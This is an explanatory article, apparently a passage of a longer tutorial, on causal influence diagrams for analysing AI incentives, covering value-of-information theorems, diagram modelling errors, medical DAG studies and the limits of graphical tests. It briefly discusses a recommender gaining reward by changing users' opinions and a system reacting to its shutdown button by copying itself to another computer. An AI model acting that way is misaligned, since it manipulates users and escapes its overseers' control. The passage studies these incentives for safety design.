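In the next example, Ann sees a coin land on 0 or 1. She then names page 0 or page 1 of a two-page notebook that neither she nor her teammate Ben can open. Ben also sees the coin, hears which page Ann named, and is told the entry on that page. He then gives an answer, and the team's score may depend on the coin, the notebook and his answer. No link fails the required test, so there should be a scoring rule that makes the coin valuable to Ann.

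The single-decision recipe would award one point if the answer matches the coin, regardless of the notebook. Ben can see the coin, so he gives the right answer whatever Ann does. She could name page 0 every time without looking at the coin and score just as well, so seeing it has no value to her under this rule.

Van Merwijk and colleagues fix this by giving Ben a task of his own. Each page now has a random bit written on it, and Ben's answer must name a page and say what its bit is. The team scores one point if he is right about the bit and another if the page he names matches the coin.

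Ben knows only the bit on Ann's page. If she has seen the coin, she names the page that matches it, Ben repeats the page and its bit, and the team scores 2. If she has not seen the coin, her page matches it only half the time. When it doesn't match, Ben does best by naming the page that matches the coin and guessing the bit, which scores 1.5 on average. The team therefore averages 1.75 when Ann has not seen the coin, so seeing it is worth 0.25 to her.

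### Giving every path its own nodes

This repair handles one extra decision, but a general proof must handle any number. The paths used to give Ben a task may also pass through other people's decisions, and those people then need tasks too.

Van Merwijk and colleagues keep track of this with a *tree of systems*. A *system* is the set of paths that make one observation useful to one decision:

- a directed path from the decision to a utility;
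- an open path from the observation to the same utility;
- for each collider on that open path, a directed path from the collider to the decision, so that the agent learns what the collider reports.

Whenever one of these paths runs through an information link into another decision, that link gets its own system, placed below the first one in the tree. The process must end because each new system belongs to a decision further downstream and the diagram is finite.

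A single node may belong to several systems and need to play a different role in each, so the proof uses a larger diagram with a separate copy of the node for each role. An *ID (influence diagram) homomorphism* maps the larger diagram back to the original and keeps the two equivalent for the purposes of the proof. It sends each node to one of the same type and respects the arrows. Copies of a decision must have matching observations, and an arrow must connect any two copies.

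After finding a model of the larger diagram in which the observation is valuable, the prover merges the copies of each node. A node that had three copies gets a value with three parts, one for each copy. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that optimal policies in the two diagrams correspond one to one, so an observation valuable in the larger diagram is also valuable in the original.

The remaining step works backwards from the last decision, where the only optimal choice is to pass on the information received. Given that, the decision before it must also pass on its information, and so on up the tree. The first decision is therefore optimal only if it uses the observation in question.

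Under the theorem, an observation of a chance event in a soluble diagram can have value exactly when its link survives the repeated cutting. The theorem does not cover observations of past decisions, because their links can pass this test and still have no value. Suppose that Ann picks 0 or 1 with no information, Ben sees her choice, and the team scores if he picks the same number. Ben's link passes the test, but he doesn't need to see Ann's choice, because they could agree beforehand to always pick 1.

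The main text and references of the 2022 paper fill eight pages. The appendix contains about twice as much text and adds 29 numbered definitions and lemmas to the 21 in the main paper. The argument still uses d-separation, probability and induction, so a newcomer could check it without learning a new branch of mathematics, but checking it would take patience, and devising it would be harder.

Applying the theorem takes a few lines. One of the paper's examples is a *supervision POMDP*, a model in which a human suggests actions to an AI system that sees the suggestions but not the state of the world. No link fails the test, and a suggestion is connected to later rewards, so the diagram admits value of information for the human's suggestions. The result is the same when the human's actions also affect the world directly. The paper also adds its test to the PyCID package, which previously handled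 this question only for single decisions, so a computer can do even the cutting.

AI systems that write proofs could reduce the effort needed for work like the appendix, since so much of it consists of checking that each transformation preserves what the earlier ones achieved. But they would help with the other toolkits too, so they would not by themselves make the diagrams easier to learn than the alternatives. A newcomer would also still need to know enough to tell a complete argument from an incomplete one like the 1999 argument.

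### Partners without an agreed code

In an *insoluble* diagram, the best rule for one decision depends on the rule followed at another. Suppose Ann sees how a coin landed and either raises a flag or leaves it down, and Ben, who sees only the flag, has to say how the coin landed. He needs to know Ann's code to choose his best answer. They score 1 every time if they have agreed on a code, and 0.5 on average if Ben cannot see the flag. Observing a past decision is therefore worth 0.5 here, so the parking example, in which it was worthless, does not generalize to every diagram.

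Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 paper includes a sound criterion for such diagrams, which can also identify past decisions that are safe to forget. It is not known whether the criterion is complete, but *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) settles part of the question.

Insoluble diagrams required another change to the construction, because in them one decision can pass information to another. In a variant of the scrambled-bit example, Ann sees both Z and W, while Ben sees only Z and a message from Ann. The team scores 1 if Ben states the hidden bit Q. The construction is meant to make Z valuable to Ben, but Ann can work out Q and send it to him, so he doesn't need Z.

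Carey and colleagues prevent this by hiding more information than Ann can send. Q becomes a notebook with a random bit on each of two pages, Z picks a page, and W is the entry on that page. Ben must name a page and state its entry, and Ann's message can be only one bit long. If Ben sees Z, Ann sends the entry, Ben adds the page number, and they score 1. If Ben doesn't see Z, one bit is too little to convey both the page and its entry. They can agree that Ben always answers about page 0. Ann then knows the entry half the time and guesses otherwise, for an average score of 0.75. No other plan does better.

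In the general proof, the hidden strings must be longer than anything earlier decisions could pass on. The paper describes the models using repeated exponents, with 2 raised to a power that is itself a power of 2, and so on.

The 2020 criterion classifies an observation as worthless only if several conditions all hold. The 2024 theorem concerns one of them, which requires, roughly, that the choice of rule at certain decisions gives no further information about the outcome once those decisions and their other observations are known. Carey and colleagues prove that if this condition fails for every observation in a diagram, and every observation passes the basic single-decision tests, then each observation is valuable in at least one model. The flag example meets both requirements.

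They leave open whether the other conditions are necessary, and therefore whether the criterion is complete. They also present diagrams in which they struggled to show that an observation could be valuable. If the criterion is incomplete, those diagrams may help someone prove that it is.

For diagrams with several decisions, the 2022 theorem covers only value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues list response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives as future work.

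What a "yes" from the criteria means depends on the diagram. In a soluble diagram, if the link from a chance event survives the repeated cutting, some model makes observing that event valuable. In an insoluble diagram outside the class that Carey and colleagues covered, a "yes" may mean only that nobody has found a way to rule that value out.

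## Drawing the right diagram

The theorems behind the criteria assume the arrows are correct. Someone who reads the paths correctly off a wrong diagram gets a correct answer about a different system, and the test doesn't reveal the mistake. So paths being easy to read helps only after the modelling is done.

### Diagrams that fit the same data

Comparing a diagram with data doesn't always reveal its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues show this with two pairs of diagrams in an appendix to their 2021 paper. The two diagrams in each pair give the same probability to every combination of outcomes, whatever policy the agent follows, but only one has the true causal structure and gets the incentives right. The appendix uses abstract variables, so the example here uses a lawn and a camera instead.

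In the first pair, the wrong diagram lacks an arrow. Suppose it is the dry season, and Mr Jones's soil is wet exactly when he runs the sprinkler. Wet soil is worth 2 to him and running the sprinkler costs 1. The true diagram has three arrows:

- sprinkler → soil
- soil → utility
- sprinkler → utility (the water bill)

The wrong diagram leaves out the arrow from soil to utility. It can still fit the data if utility is 1 when the sprinkler is on and 0 when it is off. Because the sprinkler alone determines the state of the soil, no record of Mr Jones's watering could show which diagram is right.

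In the true model, the soil has value of control, because if it were wet anyway, Mr Jones could leave the sprinkler off and get 2 instead of 1. The soil also has an instrumental control incentive, because if he ran the sprinkler and the soil stayed as dry as if he hadn't, he would pay the bill without any benefit and get −1. In the wrong diagram, no path leads from soil to utility, so the soil can have neither incentive. Anyone who believed that diagram would have to conclude that Mr Jones runs the sprinkler for its own sake.

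In the second pair, an arrow points the wrong way. Someone in another room sets a switch at random, and the switch controls a lamp. An automatic camera detects whether the lamp is on and chooses an exposure. A correctly exposed picture scores 2 with the lamp on and 1 with it off, and a badly exposed picture scores 0. The true diagram has the arrows switch → lamp, lamp → exposure, lamp → score and exposure → score.

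Flipping the switch changes the exposure under every optimal policy, so the switch has a response incentive. It also has value of control, because the camera averages 1.5 but would score 2 every time if it could keep the lamp on. If we reverse the first arrow, the lamp comes on at random and the switch follows it. The switch is still up exactly when the lamp is on, and the records look the same. But no arrow leaves the switch any more, so the diagram admits neither incentive.

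Varying the agent's policy would not expose either mistake. Someone would have to change the other variables directly, by pouring water on the lawn while the sprinkler is off, or by flipping the switch in the other room.

Both wrong diagrams count as causal under a weaker convention that David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed in the 1990s, so someone who learned influence diagrams from the older literature could reasonably draw either one. Everitt and colleagues point out that value of information is the only incentive that does not need causal arrows, because it depends only on which variables carry information about which others. For example, both versions of the second diagram show that a camera that can detect the lamp gains nothing from seeing the switch.

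The problem also arises outside incentive analysis. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, warns that different causal structures can produce identical statistical associations and advises researchers to base their arrows on knowledge of the subject.

### The modeller's choices

The grade-prediction diagram has seven nodes, which make 21 pairs. Seven of those pairs have an arrow. Leaving an arrow out of each of the other fourteen means assuming that neither variable directly affects the other, even slightly.

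One of these gaps is between gender and grade. Suppose that markers at the university slightly favour women, so that an arrow runs from gender to grade. The path gender → grade → accuracy is then open, because it avoids both the known school and the known prediction. Gender becomes a requisite observation, and the diagram now admits value of information, a response incentive and value of control for it, none of which it admitted before. This would be true even if the favouritism were worth only half a mark.

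Leaving out a variable can be just as serious. The framework requires the background variables to be independent, so anything that affects two nodes needs a node of its own. Family income, for example, might affect both an applicant's choice of school and their later grades. Adding it creates the path race → high school ← income → grade → accuracy. The school is a collider on this path and an input to the model, so the path is open. The diagram now admits value of information for race. Once the school is known, race can be evidence about income, just as an earthquake was evidence about burglars once the alarm had rung.

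The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the system into nodes. The recommender's diagram has separate nodes for a user's original and influenced opinions. If a modeller merges them into one node called "opinions", the arrows form a loop from opinions to the system's model of them, then to posts and back to opinions. These diagrams can't contain loops. Deleting the arrow from posts to opinions fixes this, but it also removes the instrumental control incentive that the modeller was probably looking for.

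Listing what the agent observes can be harder than it seems. Suppose the university removed the response incentive on race by no longer giving the model each applicant's high school, and then adds a personal essay to the model's inputs. If applicants mention their schools in their essays, the path race → high school → essay → prediction brings the incentive back. The designers may not realise that adding the essay also gives the model information about applicants' schools.

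Finally, the utility node has to represent what the system maximises, which may not be what its owners want. The recommender's owners might care about how well posts suit the opinions users arrived with. If a modeller draws that as the utility, with arrows from posts and original opinions, no path to the utility passes through influenced opinions, so the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on them. The diagram would then describe what the owners want, but not the system they built, which maximises clicks.

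### Which mistakes give false reassurance

Except for information links, an arrow missing from the diagram can produce only a false "no" about an incentive, while a superfluous arrow can produce a false "yes". Any model that fits a diagram also fits the same diagram with an extra arrow, because a node's function can ignore one of its parents. Adding an arrow therefore can't rule out an incentive that the diagram already admitted. The exception is value of information, which stops applying to a variable that the new arrow puts downstream of the decision.

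Information links are different because they change which policies the agent can use. For example, removing the link from high school made race worth knowing.

For safety work, a false "no" is usually the worse mistake. A cautious modeller could guard against it by drawing every arrow they can't rule out. In the grade diagram, seven of the fourteen gaps are between facts about the students (gender, race, school, education and grade). Filling all seven with arrows that run forward in time changes four of the eleven "no" verdicts to "yes". These are all three that the gender arrow reversed, plus value of information for race. The other seven stay "no" because they depend on what the model sees, the order of events and the assumption that a prediction doesn't change anything about the student.

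So caution weakens the analysis without making it useless. It also makes the diagram more crowded, and crowded diagrams are harder to read.

### How people fare with causal diagrams

Without a study of the incentive criteria themselves, the nearest evidence about drawing diagrams comes from medicine. Medical researchers use causal diagrams to decide which other variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of an *exposure*, such as a treatment, on an *outcome*. A *confounder* affects both the exposure and the outcome, so ignoring it biases the estimate. A *mediator* lies on a causal path from exposure to outcome, so adjusting for it hides part of the effect.

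In *Might Temporal Logic Improve the Specification of Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs)?*, Ellison (2021) examined worksheets from 85 third-year medical students in Leeds. After an introductory lecture, each student chose a question about health care, listed variables that might affect the outcome, sorted them by role and drew a diagram. The worksheet included a reminder that causes come before their effects.

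Of the 66 diagrams the students drew, only one contained a loop and only one used lines without arrowheads, so most students had picked up the notation. Yet every diagram had at least one technical error, mostly missing arrows. Nine lacked the arrow from exposure to outcome, the effect the student proposed to study. Only five students gave every variable the right role, and Ellison calculated that 50 of the diagrams, about 76%, would have led to biased estimates.

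These students were beginners working under a time limit, and Ellison was the only assessor. The standard for arrows was also strict, since students were supposed to connect every earlier variable to every later one. The 76% figure counts only variables in the wrong roles, so it doesn't depend on that standard, but it does depend on Ellison's judgment of which roles were right.

Trained researchers find some of the same things hard. In *Assessing Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices towards Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Barnard-Mayers, Childs and colleagues surveyed epidemiologists and other medical researchers in 2019, and mainly analysed the 400 responses that came through Twitter. More than two-thirds of these respondents had formal training in causal graphs. Half knew that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, although the only other options were the reverse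 and "I don't know". Respondents with training did better than those without.

Respondents most often named choosing which arrows to omit as a challenge in building diagrams. More than half put identifying collider bias among the hardest parts of assessing a diagram. The sample was not random, and people who answer a Twitter survey about causal graphs probably know more about them than their colleagues do.

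Writing the survey was also difficult. One question showed two diagrams and asked which would allow researchers to estimate an effect without error. Most respondents (62%) chose the intended answer, but Barnard-Mayers and colleagues later learned that neither answer was exactly right.

*Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using DAGs. Only 62% made a diagram available, and about half reported which variables their diagram implied they should adjust for. None reported checking the diagram against the data. Such a check can't separate the pairs in the appendix, but it can catch many other mistakes.

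The typical diagram had 12 nodes and 29 arrows, less than half the arrows possible. In 17% of the diagrams, at least one node combined several variables, which can hide the kind of distinction the recommender's diagram needs. Tennant and colleagues did not judge whether the diagrams were correct, because nobody knows the true causal process. On their first pass, they miscounted the nodes or arrows in 39% of the diagrams, and they made more mistakes on larger ones.

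Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 diagrams from 66 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Only 15% of the diagrams had citations to published evidence for their arrows. In 54% of cases, the researchers who ran the study adjusted for different variables from those their diagram indicated.

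That 54% doesn't measure how often researchers misread their diagrams. Nineteen analyses left out confounders that were in the diagram, but fifteen did so because data were missing, and the researchers explained the other four. The 23 analyses that adjusted for variables without any basis in the diagram are harder to excuse, because the researchers either didn't follow their diagram or didn't believe it.

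We can't apply any of these error rates to incentive analysis. The medical researchers were asking a different question, often with larger diagrams than the examples in the incentive literature. Incentive analysis also requires choosing a utility and deciding what an agent observes, which these studies didn't test.

The difficulty with missing arrows probably carries over, because a missing arrow means the same thing in both fields. The kind of error the students made most often can also lead someone to conclude that there is no incentive when there is one. We still don't know whether competent people would draw the same diagram of the same AI system. Ellison's students each chose their own question, so their diagrams can't be compared to find out.

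### What designers know about their own systems

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like causal models generally, requires knowing the causal relationships. They argue that this is less of a problem for incentive design, because these relationships "often follow directly from the design choices for an agent and its objective."

This reply covers only some of the fourteen gaps in the grade diagram. The designers can vouch for six. They know that the model doesn't receive the applicant's race or quality of education, and because they wrote the scoring rule, they know that accuracy depends directly only on the prediction and the grade. Another seven gaps are between facts about the students, such as gender and grades, and building the model doesn't help the designers verify those.

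The last gap, between the prediction and the grade, is partly under the designers' control. They know that the model can't see future grades. But if the university puts students with high predicted grades into better classes, the prediction affects the grade. The diagram then needs an arrow from prediction to grade, and it admits an instrumental control incentive on grades because the model could improve its accuracy by making its predictions come true. Whether this arrow belongs in the diagram depends on how the admissions office uses the predictions, and the designers may not find that out until after the model is in use.

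The recommender divides in a similar way. Its designers know that it earns clicks and that it chooses posts using only its model of the user's opinions. But they would need experiments or outside research to learn whether posts change users' opinions and whether those opinions affect what users click on.

Even good knowledge of the system can go out of date. In the redesigned recommender, the designers can rule out any effect of influenced opinions on the reward while the click predictor stays fixed. But suppose they retrain the predictor every month on new clicks from people whose opinions the posts have already changed. Influenced opinions then affect the training data, which affect the predictor, which sets later rewards. If the decision is a choice of policy for the whole period, retraining restores the path that the redesign removed, and a diagram drawn at launch would omit that path.

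Designers know least about what the system has learned. They choose the training objective, but the trained network may pursue something else that happened to earn high scores during training. A modeller analysing that network's incentives would then need a different utility node, and could not work out what it should be from the design alone.

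## What a diagram alone cannot settle

If the modeller has drawn every arrow correctly, the path tests give correct results. But each result is about the whole set of models that fit the arrows, and those models can differ greatly.

### One verdict for four recommenders

In one example, a recommender's decision D is 1 if it shows heated posts and 0 if it shows calm ones. The user's opinion O always equals D, so heated posts change the user's mind every time. Utility is 10D + bO, where heated posts add 10 directly and the change of opinion adds b.

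The diagram has three arrows: decision → opinion, opinion → utility and decision → utility. Calm posts have a utility of 0 and heated posts have a utility of 10 + b, so heated posts are optimal whenever b is above −10.

We find the effect through opinion with the nested counterfactual, which keeps the heated posts but gives the user the opinion that calm posts would have left. That earns 10 whatever b is, so the effect through opinion is b.

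| b | Utility with heated posts | Heated posts, opinion unchanged | Effect through opinion | Instrumental control incentive | Value of control over opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.01 | 10 | 0.01 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | yes | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | no | 0 |
| −3 | 7 | 10 | −3 | yes | 3 |

All four models share a diagram, and the path test returns "yes" for it because a diagram admits an incentive if at least one set of numbers produces that incentive. The test therefore gives the same answer for a model with an incentive too small to matter, one with a large incentive, one with no incentive, and one where the effect lowers the recommender's utility.

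In the last row, −3 counts as an incentive just as 5 does, because the definition only requires the two utilities to differ. But changing the user's opinion lowers this recommender's utility, and it does so only because heated posts raise its utility more in other ways. If it could choose the rule that produces opinions, it would keep them unchanged and get a utility of 10 instead of 7, which is why value of control is positive only in that row.

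A "no" would settle the matter. If the designers change the reward to remove the arrow from opinion to utility, there is no b to consider.

How often an incentive the diagram admits is actually present depends on the kind of incentive. In this example, the instrumental control incentive vanishes only if b is exactly 0, so someone who knows nothing about b should expect at least a small effect. But value of information can be zero over a range of parameter values. The earlier gambler can look at a card showing whether the stake is $1 or $100. If the odds favour accepting the bet at either stake, the card is worthless, and it stays worthless if the odds shift slightly.

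In all four models, the direct payoff of 10 is enough for the recommender to show heated posts, so it does not show them *because* they change opinions. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention that captures this sense of "because" by asking whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. Here, the recommender would not. But if heated posts had a direct payoff of −1 and b were 5, their total payoff would be 4. Without the effect on opinion, it would be −1, and the recommender would switch to calm posts.

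Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that this other definition leads to the same path test. So you can't tell from the arrows whether a recommender sets out to change minds or would have shown the same posts anyway.

### How much, and in which direction

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results "will not help with subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". They also noted that the modeller has to know the causal relationships, and that relationships that change are hard to express in causal diagrams.

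Designers often need to compare magnitudes, which the diagram doesn't show. Suppose one redesign of the recommender cuts b from 5 to 0.01 and another leaves it at 5. The first is probably good enough, while the second achieves nothing. Both keep the arrow from opinion to utility, so the graphical criterion gives the same "yes" for both.

The strength of an instrumental control incentive is the difference between the two sides of the inequality in the incentive's definition, a quantity Pearl had already studied as the *natural indirect effect*. Value of information is also defined as a number. Anyone with the full model can calculate either one, but the path tests show only whether it can differ from zero.

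A diagram also cannot show whether a system will respond in the way its designers want. They may want it to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it stops when someone presses the button. The graphical test can establish that such an incentive is possible. But a policy counts as responding if pressing the button changes its decision in any way, even if the system reacts by copying itself to another computer. In their post, Everitt and colleagues leave to future work the question of when an agent will respond *appropriately*.

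### Systems that fall short of the optimum

The number b measures what an agent stands to gain, not how strongly a trained system reacts to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes measuring the reaction itself. In 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. Su's incentives resemble an employee's pay and working conditions, so the experiment doesn't test the path criteria, but it illustrates how an apparent incentive can leave behaviour unchanged.

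All four definitions in the 2021 framework refer to optimal policies or the best achievable utility. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make full use of their abilities, which is a closely related question.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks. It could measure any block any number of times. The measurements were noisy, with a typical error of about 10% of the block's height, and the instructions explained that repeated measurements would help.

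The researchers also had each model estimate a block's height as its only task. They used its accuracy there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. They then scored its real towers on a scale where 0 means picking blocks at random and 1 means using its abilities fully.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In a harder version of the task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and their shortfall was small enough that it might have been due to chance.

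Repeated measurements have value of information in this task, yet the models often took too few to estimate each block's height well. So a system may not fully act on an incentive even when it is present, not merely admitted by the diagram.

The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models may do better. The models may also have learned in training to keep their answers short. If so, they were trading tower height against brevity, and the utility node would need redrawing. But even a score of 1 would not have satisfied the path criteria's assumption, because it means only that a model did as well as its own abilities allow, and an optimal policy is not limited by those abilities.

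Whether a diagram's "no" still holds when the system is not optimal depends on the incentive. For instrumental control incentives, the soundness proof covers every policy, optimal or not. If no path runs from the decision through opinion to utility, then no recommender, however badly trained, can gain utility by changing opinions, though it might still have learned to change them.

For response incentives, a "no" guarantees much less, only that *some* optimal policy ignores the variable. In the grade-prediction diagram, gender has no response incentive. But suppose students from a certain school are equally likely to get a B or a C, whatever their gender, and a prediction scores only if it is exactly right. A model could then predict B for the men and C for the women and be as accurate as any other, so a policy that discriminates by gender can be optimal. The diagram shows that a model doesn't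 need to discriminate to be as accurate as possible, but even a perfectly trained model still might.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that a system's behaviour depends on its incentives, but also on computational limits, the choice of learning algorithm and the system's interface with its environment.

### Effects that earn nothing

As with the earlier redesign of the recommender, removing the incentive to change opinions doesn't stop the posts from changing them. If utility is just 10D, heated posts are still optimal, and nothing has improved for the user.

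A careful reader can see that this might happen, because the arrow from decision to opinion is still there. But listing everything downstream of a decision only gives the variables that the decision *could* affect. The reader can't tell from that list which of them the optimal policy will change. Nor can they tell whether the change would do any harm, because no utility node represents harm to the user.

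Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an environment *stable* if an agent with no motive to influence it is unlikely to damage it by accident. They compare such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places, but which you could use as a mallet without opening it. Removing an agent's incentive to control something makes the system safe only if that thing is stable. A single counterexample can show that something is not stable, but proving stability remains an open problem.

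Another simulation had recommenders serve ten types of article to ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and users who clicked came back more often. Some recommenders competed on ordinary clicks. Others were scored as if their recommendations had not changed anyone's preferences, which removed the incentive to change them.

Preferences drifted more slowly under the second kind of scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, so the incentive had caused some of the drift. But they still drifted. Even random recommendations changed preferences a little, and accurate recommenders changed them faster, because a recommender that can predict what someone likes keeps showing them the same topic.

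Farquhar and colleagues built that feedback into the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how much real users change. It does show that a system can push users steadily in one direction even when the diagram's "no" is correct, and that it can push harder as it gets better at its job.

### Arrows that come and go

An arrow shows that one variable can affect another, but not when. The same arrow represents an effect that occurs every day and one that occurs only on Tuesdays.

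Armstrong's coin-toss scheme for the question-answering system uses separate diagrams for heads and tails. If we combine them into one diagram with a node for the coin, we need an arrow from answer to world for heads, when people read the answer, and an arrow from world to reward for tails, when a machine checks it. These arrows complete the path answer → world → reward, so the test returns "yes". That result is correct for the arrows alone, because some other system with the same arrows would have the incentive. But Armstrong's system avoids the incentive because no coin toss activates both arrows.

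A modeller can represent changes over time by drawing separate nodes and arrows for each time step. This works well when the changes happen at fixed times, but less well when they depend on earlier events. For example, if a system might gain internet access halfway through, depending on what happened before, the diagram needs every arrow that internet access could create, and many verdicts change from "no" to "yes".

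Other parts of the system can also adapt, which creates a subtler problem. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) learns to predict how much reward each available action brings, and another (the actor) picks an action with a high predicted reward. Actions change the state of the environment, and the state affects the reward.

The actor's utility is the score the critic gives its action, and no path runs from the action through the state to that score. The actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state under the single-agent test. But the critic learns from the reward, so it comes to give high scores to actions that steer the state towards high reward, and the actor picks those actions. Together they behave as though they were trying to control the state.

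*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proves that, in a one-step version of this system, the pair can count as a single agent whose utility is the reward. The path action → state → reward then passes the test. The arrows are correct in both descriptions, but the descriptions differ about what the agent is, and the test's result depends on that choice. As a safeguard, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest using the single-decision test only when nothing else in the system would adapt to the change being considered.

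### Questions with no node to attach them to

The limits so far all concern questions that can be expressed in a diagram, but some questions in alignment theory do not fit naturally into one.

A diagram alone cannot settle how agents reason about their own reasoning. For example, a program might act only once it has proved that acting is safe, where the statement to be proved mentions the program itself. A modeller could add a chance node for whether such a proof exists, but the arrows would not determine what probability to give it, or what the program can consistently prove about its own proofs. The framework ranks all possible policies and selects the best one, without modelling the reasoning needed to find it. Logic-based agent foundations studies that reasoning.

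A diagram also can't settle how an agent should act when the world matches none of the hypotheses it can consider. An optimal policy in an influence diagram is optimal for the model's true probabilities, as if the agent knew them. Adding a node for which hypothesis is correct doesn't help if the correct one isn't among the node's possible values. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to handle this case.

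A diagram also cannot settle which solution training will reach. On normal soil, two of Mr Jones's policies tie for best, and so do the fair and unfair grade predictors at the school with equal numbers of Bs and Cs. Even the full model, including its numbers, gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Researchers in singular learning theory look for such reasons in how a network's parameters produce its behaviour.

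### The case for leaving out the numbers

The framework's developers have a good reply to much of this. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues described the focus on structure as both a strength and a weakness, and van Merwijk and colleagues did the same in 2022. They acknowledged that a graph cannot show some properties, but pointed out that their results apply even when nobody knows the precise relationships between the variables.

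This is an advantage because designers rarely know a number like b. Before a recommender launches, nobody knows how many clicks changing a user's opinion will add, so a method that required b could not be used. The designers can still show from the diagram that deleting one arrow makes the incentive impossible for any user.

The reply is much less convincing as a defence of "yes" verdicts. A "yes" is useful because it identifies which quantity to worry about, but the designer still doesn't know whether that quantity is 0.01 or 5.

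A diagram also cannot record partial knowledge of the numbers. Suppose earlier experiments suggest b is between −0.1 and 0.1. The effect through opinion is then at most a hundredth of the direct payoff, and many designers would reasonably leave the system as it is. A team that required the graphical criterion to rule out the incentive would still have to redesign the reward, and a redesign can make a system less useful. The redesign that removed the response incentive on race left the grade predictor with no useful information.

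To use the experiments, the team would have to go back to the full model and the nested counterfactual. The nested counterfactual is the hardest definition in the framework, and the path test had let them skip it.

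## Newer results that need more than reading paths

Several newer papers start from the same diagrams but address questions that the four path tests can't answer. If ease and expressive power trade off, answering these questions should require the numbers, optimal policies and nested hypotheticals that the path tests let the reader ignore.

Farquhar and colleagues use the nested counterfactual in their *path-specific objective*, which is meant to train an agent that has no incentive to influence something even when its environment would reward it for doing so. They add to the diagram a choice of which arrows count and a baseline decision for comparison. The agent's score is the effect of its decision along the chosen arrows only. For the recommender whose utility is 10D + bO, suppose calm posts are the baseline and only the direct arrow from decision to utility counts. Heated posts then score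 10 whatever b is, as they did in the nested counterfactual. Someone who can read paths can pick the arrow to leave out, but computing the score requires the functions behind the arrows, or a simulation of them. The score also leaves out losses along the excluded path, so if b were −15, the agent would show heated posts even though they would actually yield −5.

Other work tries to identify which parts of a system are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) treats an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. Mr Jones and a sprinkler on a timer may both water the lawn every day, but if the soil began to drain badly, only Mr Jones would change his rule. The paper represents this difference by giving each node a *mechanism node*, which stands for the rule that produces the node's value. For a decision, that rule is the policy. An arrow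 from the grass's mechanism node to Mr Jones's policy means that he would adapt to such a change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023) also uses mechanism nodes, for several agents with different goals. Readers can still trace paths through the larger graph, but they have to keep track of whether a change affects a value or a rule. Finding the arrows between rules is harder, because it requires working out how the best policy would change, or experimenting on the system.

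### What a robust agent must have learned

In the work covered so far, the modeller draws the diagram. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what the agent itself must have learned about cause and effect if it can cope with change. They add a set of *distributional shifts*, which are changes to how the chance variables are generated. They then represent an agent as a map from each shift to the policy, or decision rule, that the agent would follow under it.

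The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable using only its own value, for example by setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it or swapping yes for no. Hiding one of the agent's inputs also counts, as does a mixture, in which the change is chosen at random from several local interventions.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions, and knows which shift has happened.
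- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the chance variables.
- The decision affects utility only directly, never by way of a chance variable.

Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, which strengthens the result. If the agent needs certain knowledge for this easier task, it also needs that knowledge when it isn't told what has changed.

Readers can check the last assumption by reading paths, because it holds exactly when the instrumental control test is negative for every chance node. The grade predictor satisfies it if predictions don't affect grades, but the recommender doesn't, because its posts affect its utility through users' opinions. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to such cases, and Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan published a partial extension in 2025.

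Given these assumptions, in "almost all" models an optimal agent's policies determine every arrow and probability among the variables that affect utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases like the gambler's card, where a variable changes the spread of the winnings but never the best choice.

### Finding the point where the agent switches

The proof relies on finding the shift at which the agent changes its decision. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with two hidden binary variables, and the switch and lamp from the earlier camera example fit this pattern with two changes. The wiring is now faulty, so the lamp sometimes lights when the switch is down. The camera also has no light sensor, so its only information is what people have done to the room.

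The correct exposure still scores 2 with the lamp on and 1 with it off. If the lamp is on with probability L, the lamp-on exposure averages 2L and the lamp-off exposure averages 1 − L, so the camera should use the lamp-on exposure when L is above 1/3.

An investigator who can't see the lamp wants to know how often it lights when someone holds the switch down. Call that probability p. She tells the camera that a lottery will force the lamp on with probability r, and that otherwise someone will hold the switch down. The lamp is then on with probability

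L = r + (1 − r)p.

She raises r from zero and sees the camera change exposure at r = 1/6. At that point L must be 1/3, so p is 1/5.

She then repeats the exercise with the switch held up. (If the camera starts on the lamp-on exposure, she has to use a lottery that forces the lamp off instead.) If the answer differs from 1/5, the switch affects the lamp. If the lamp controlled the switch, holding the switch up would not change the answer. So the camera's choices can distinguish between two diagrams that fit the same records of the room.

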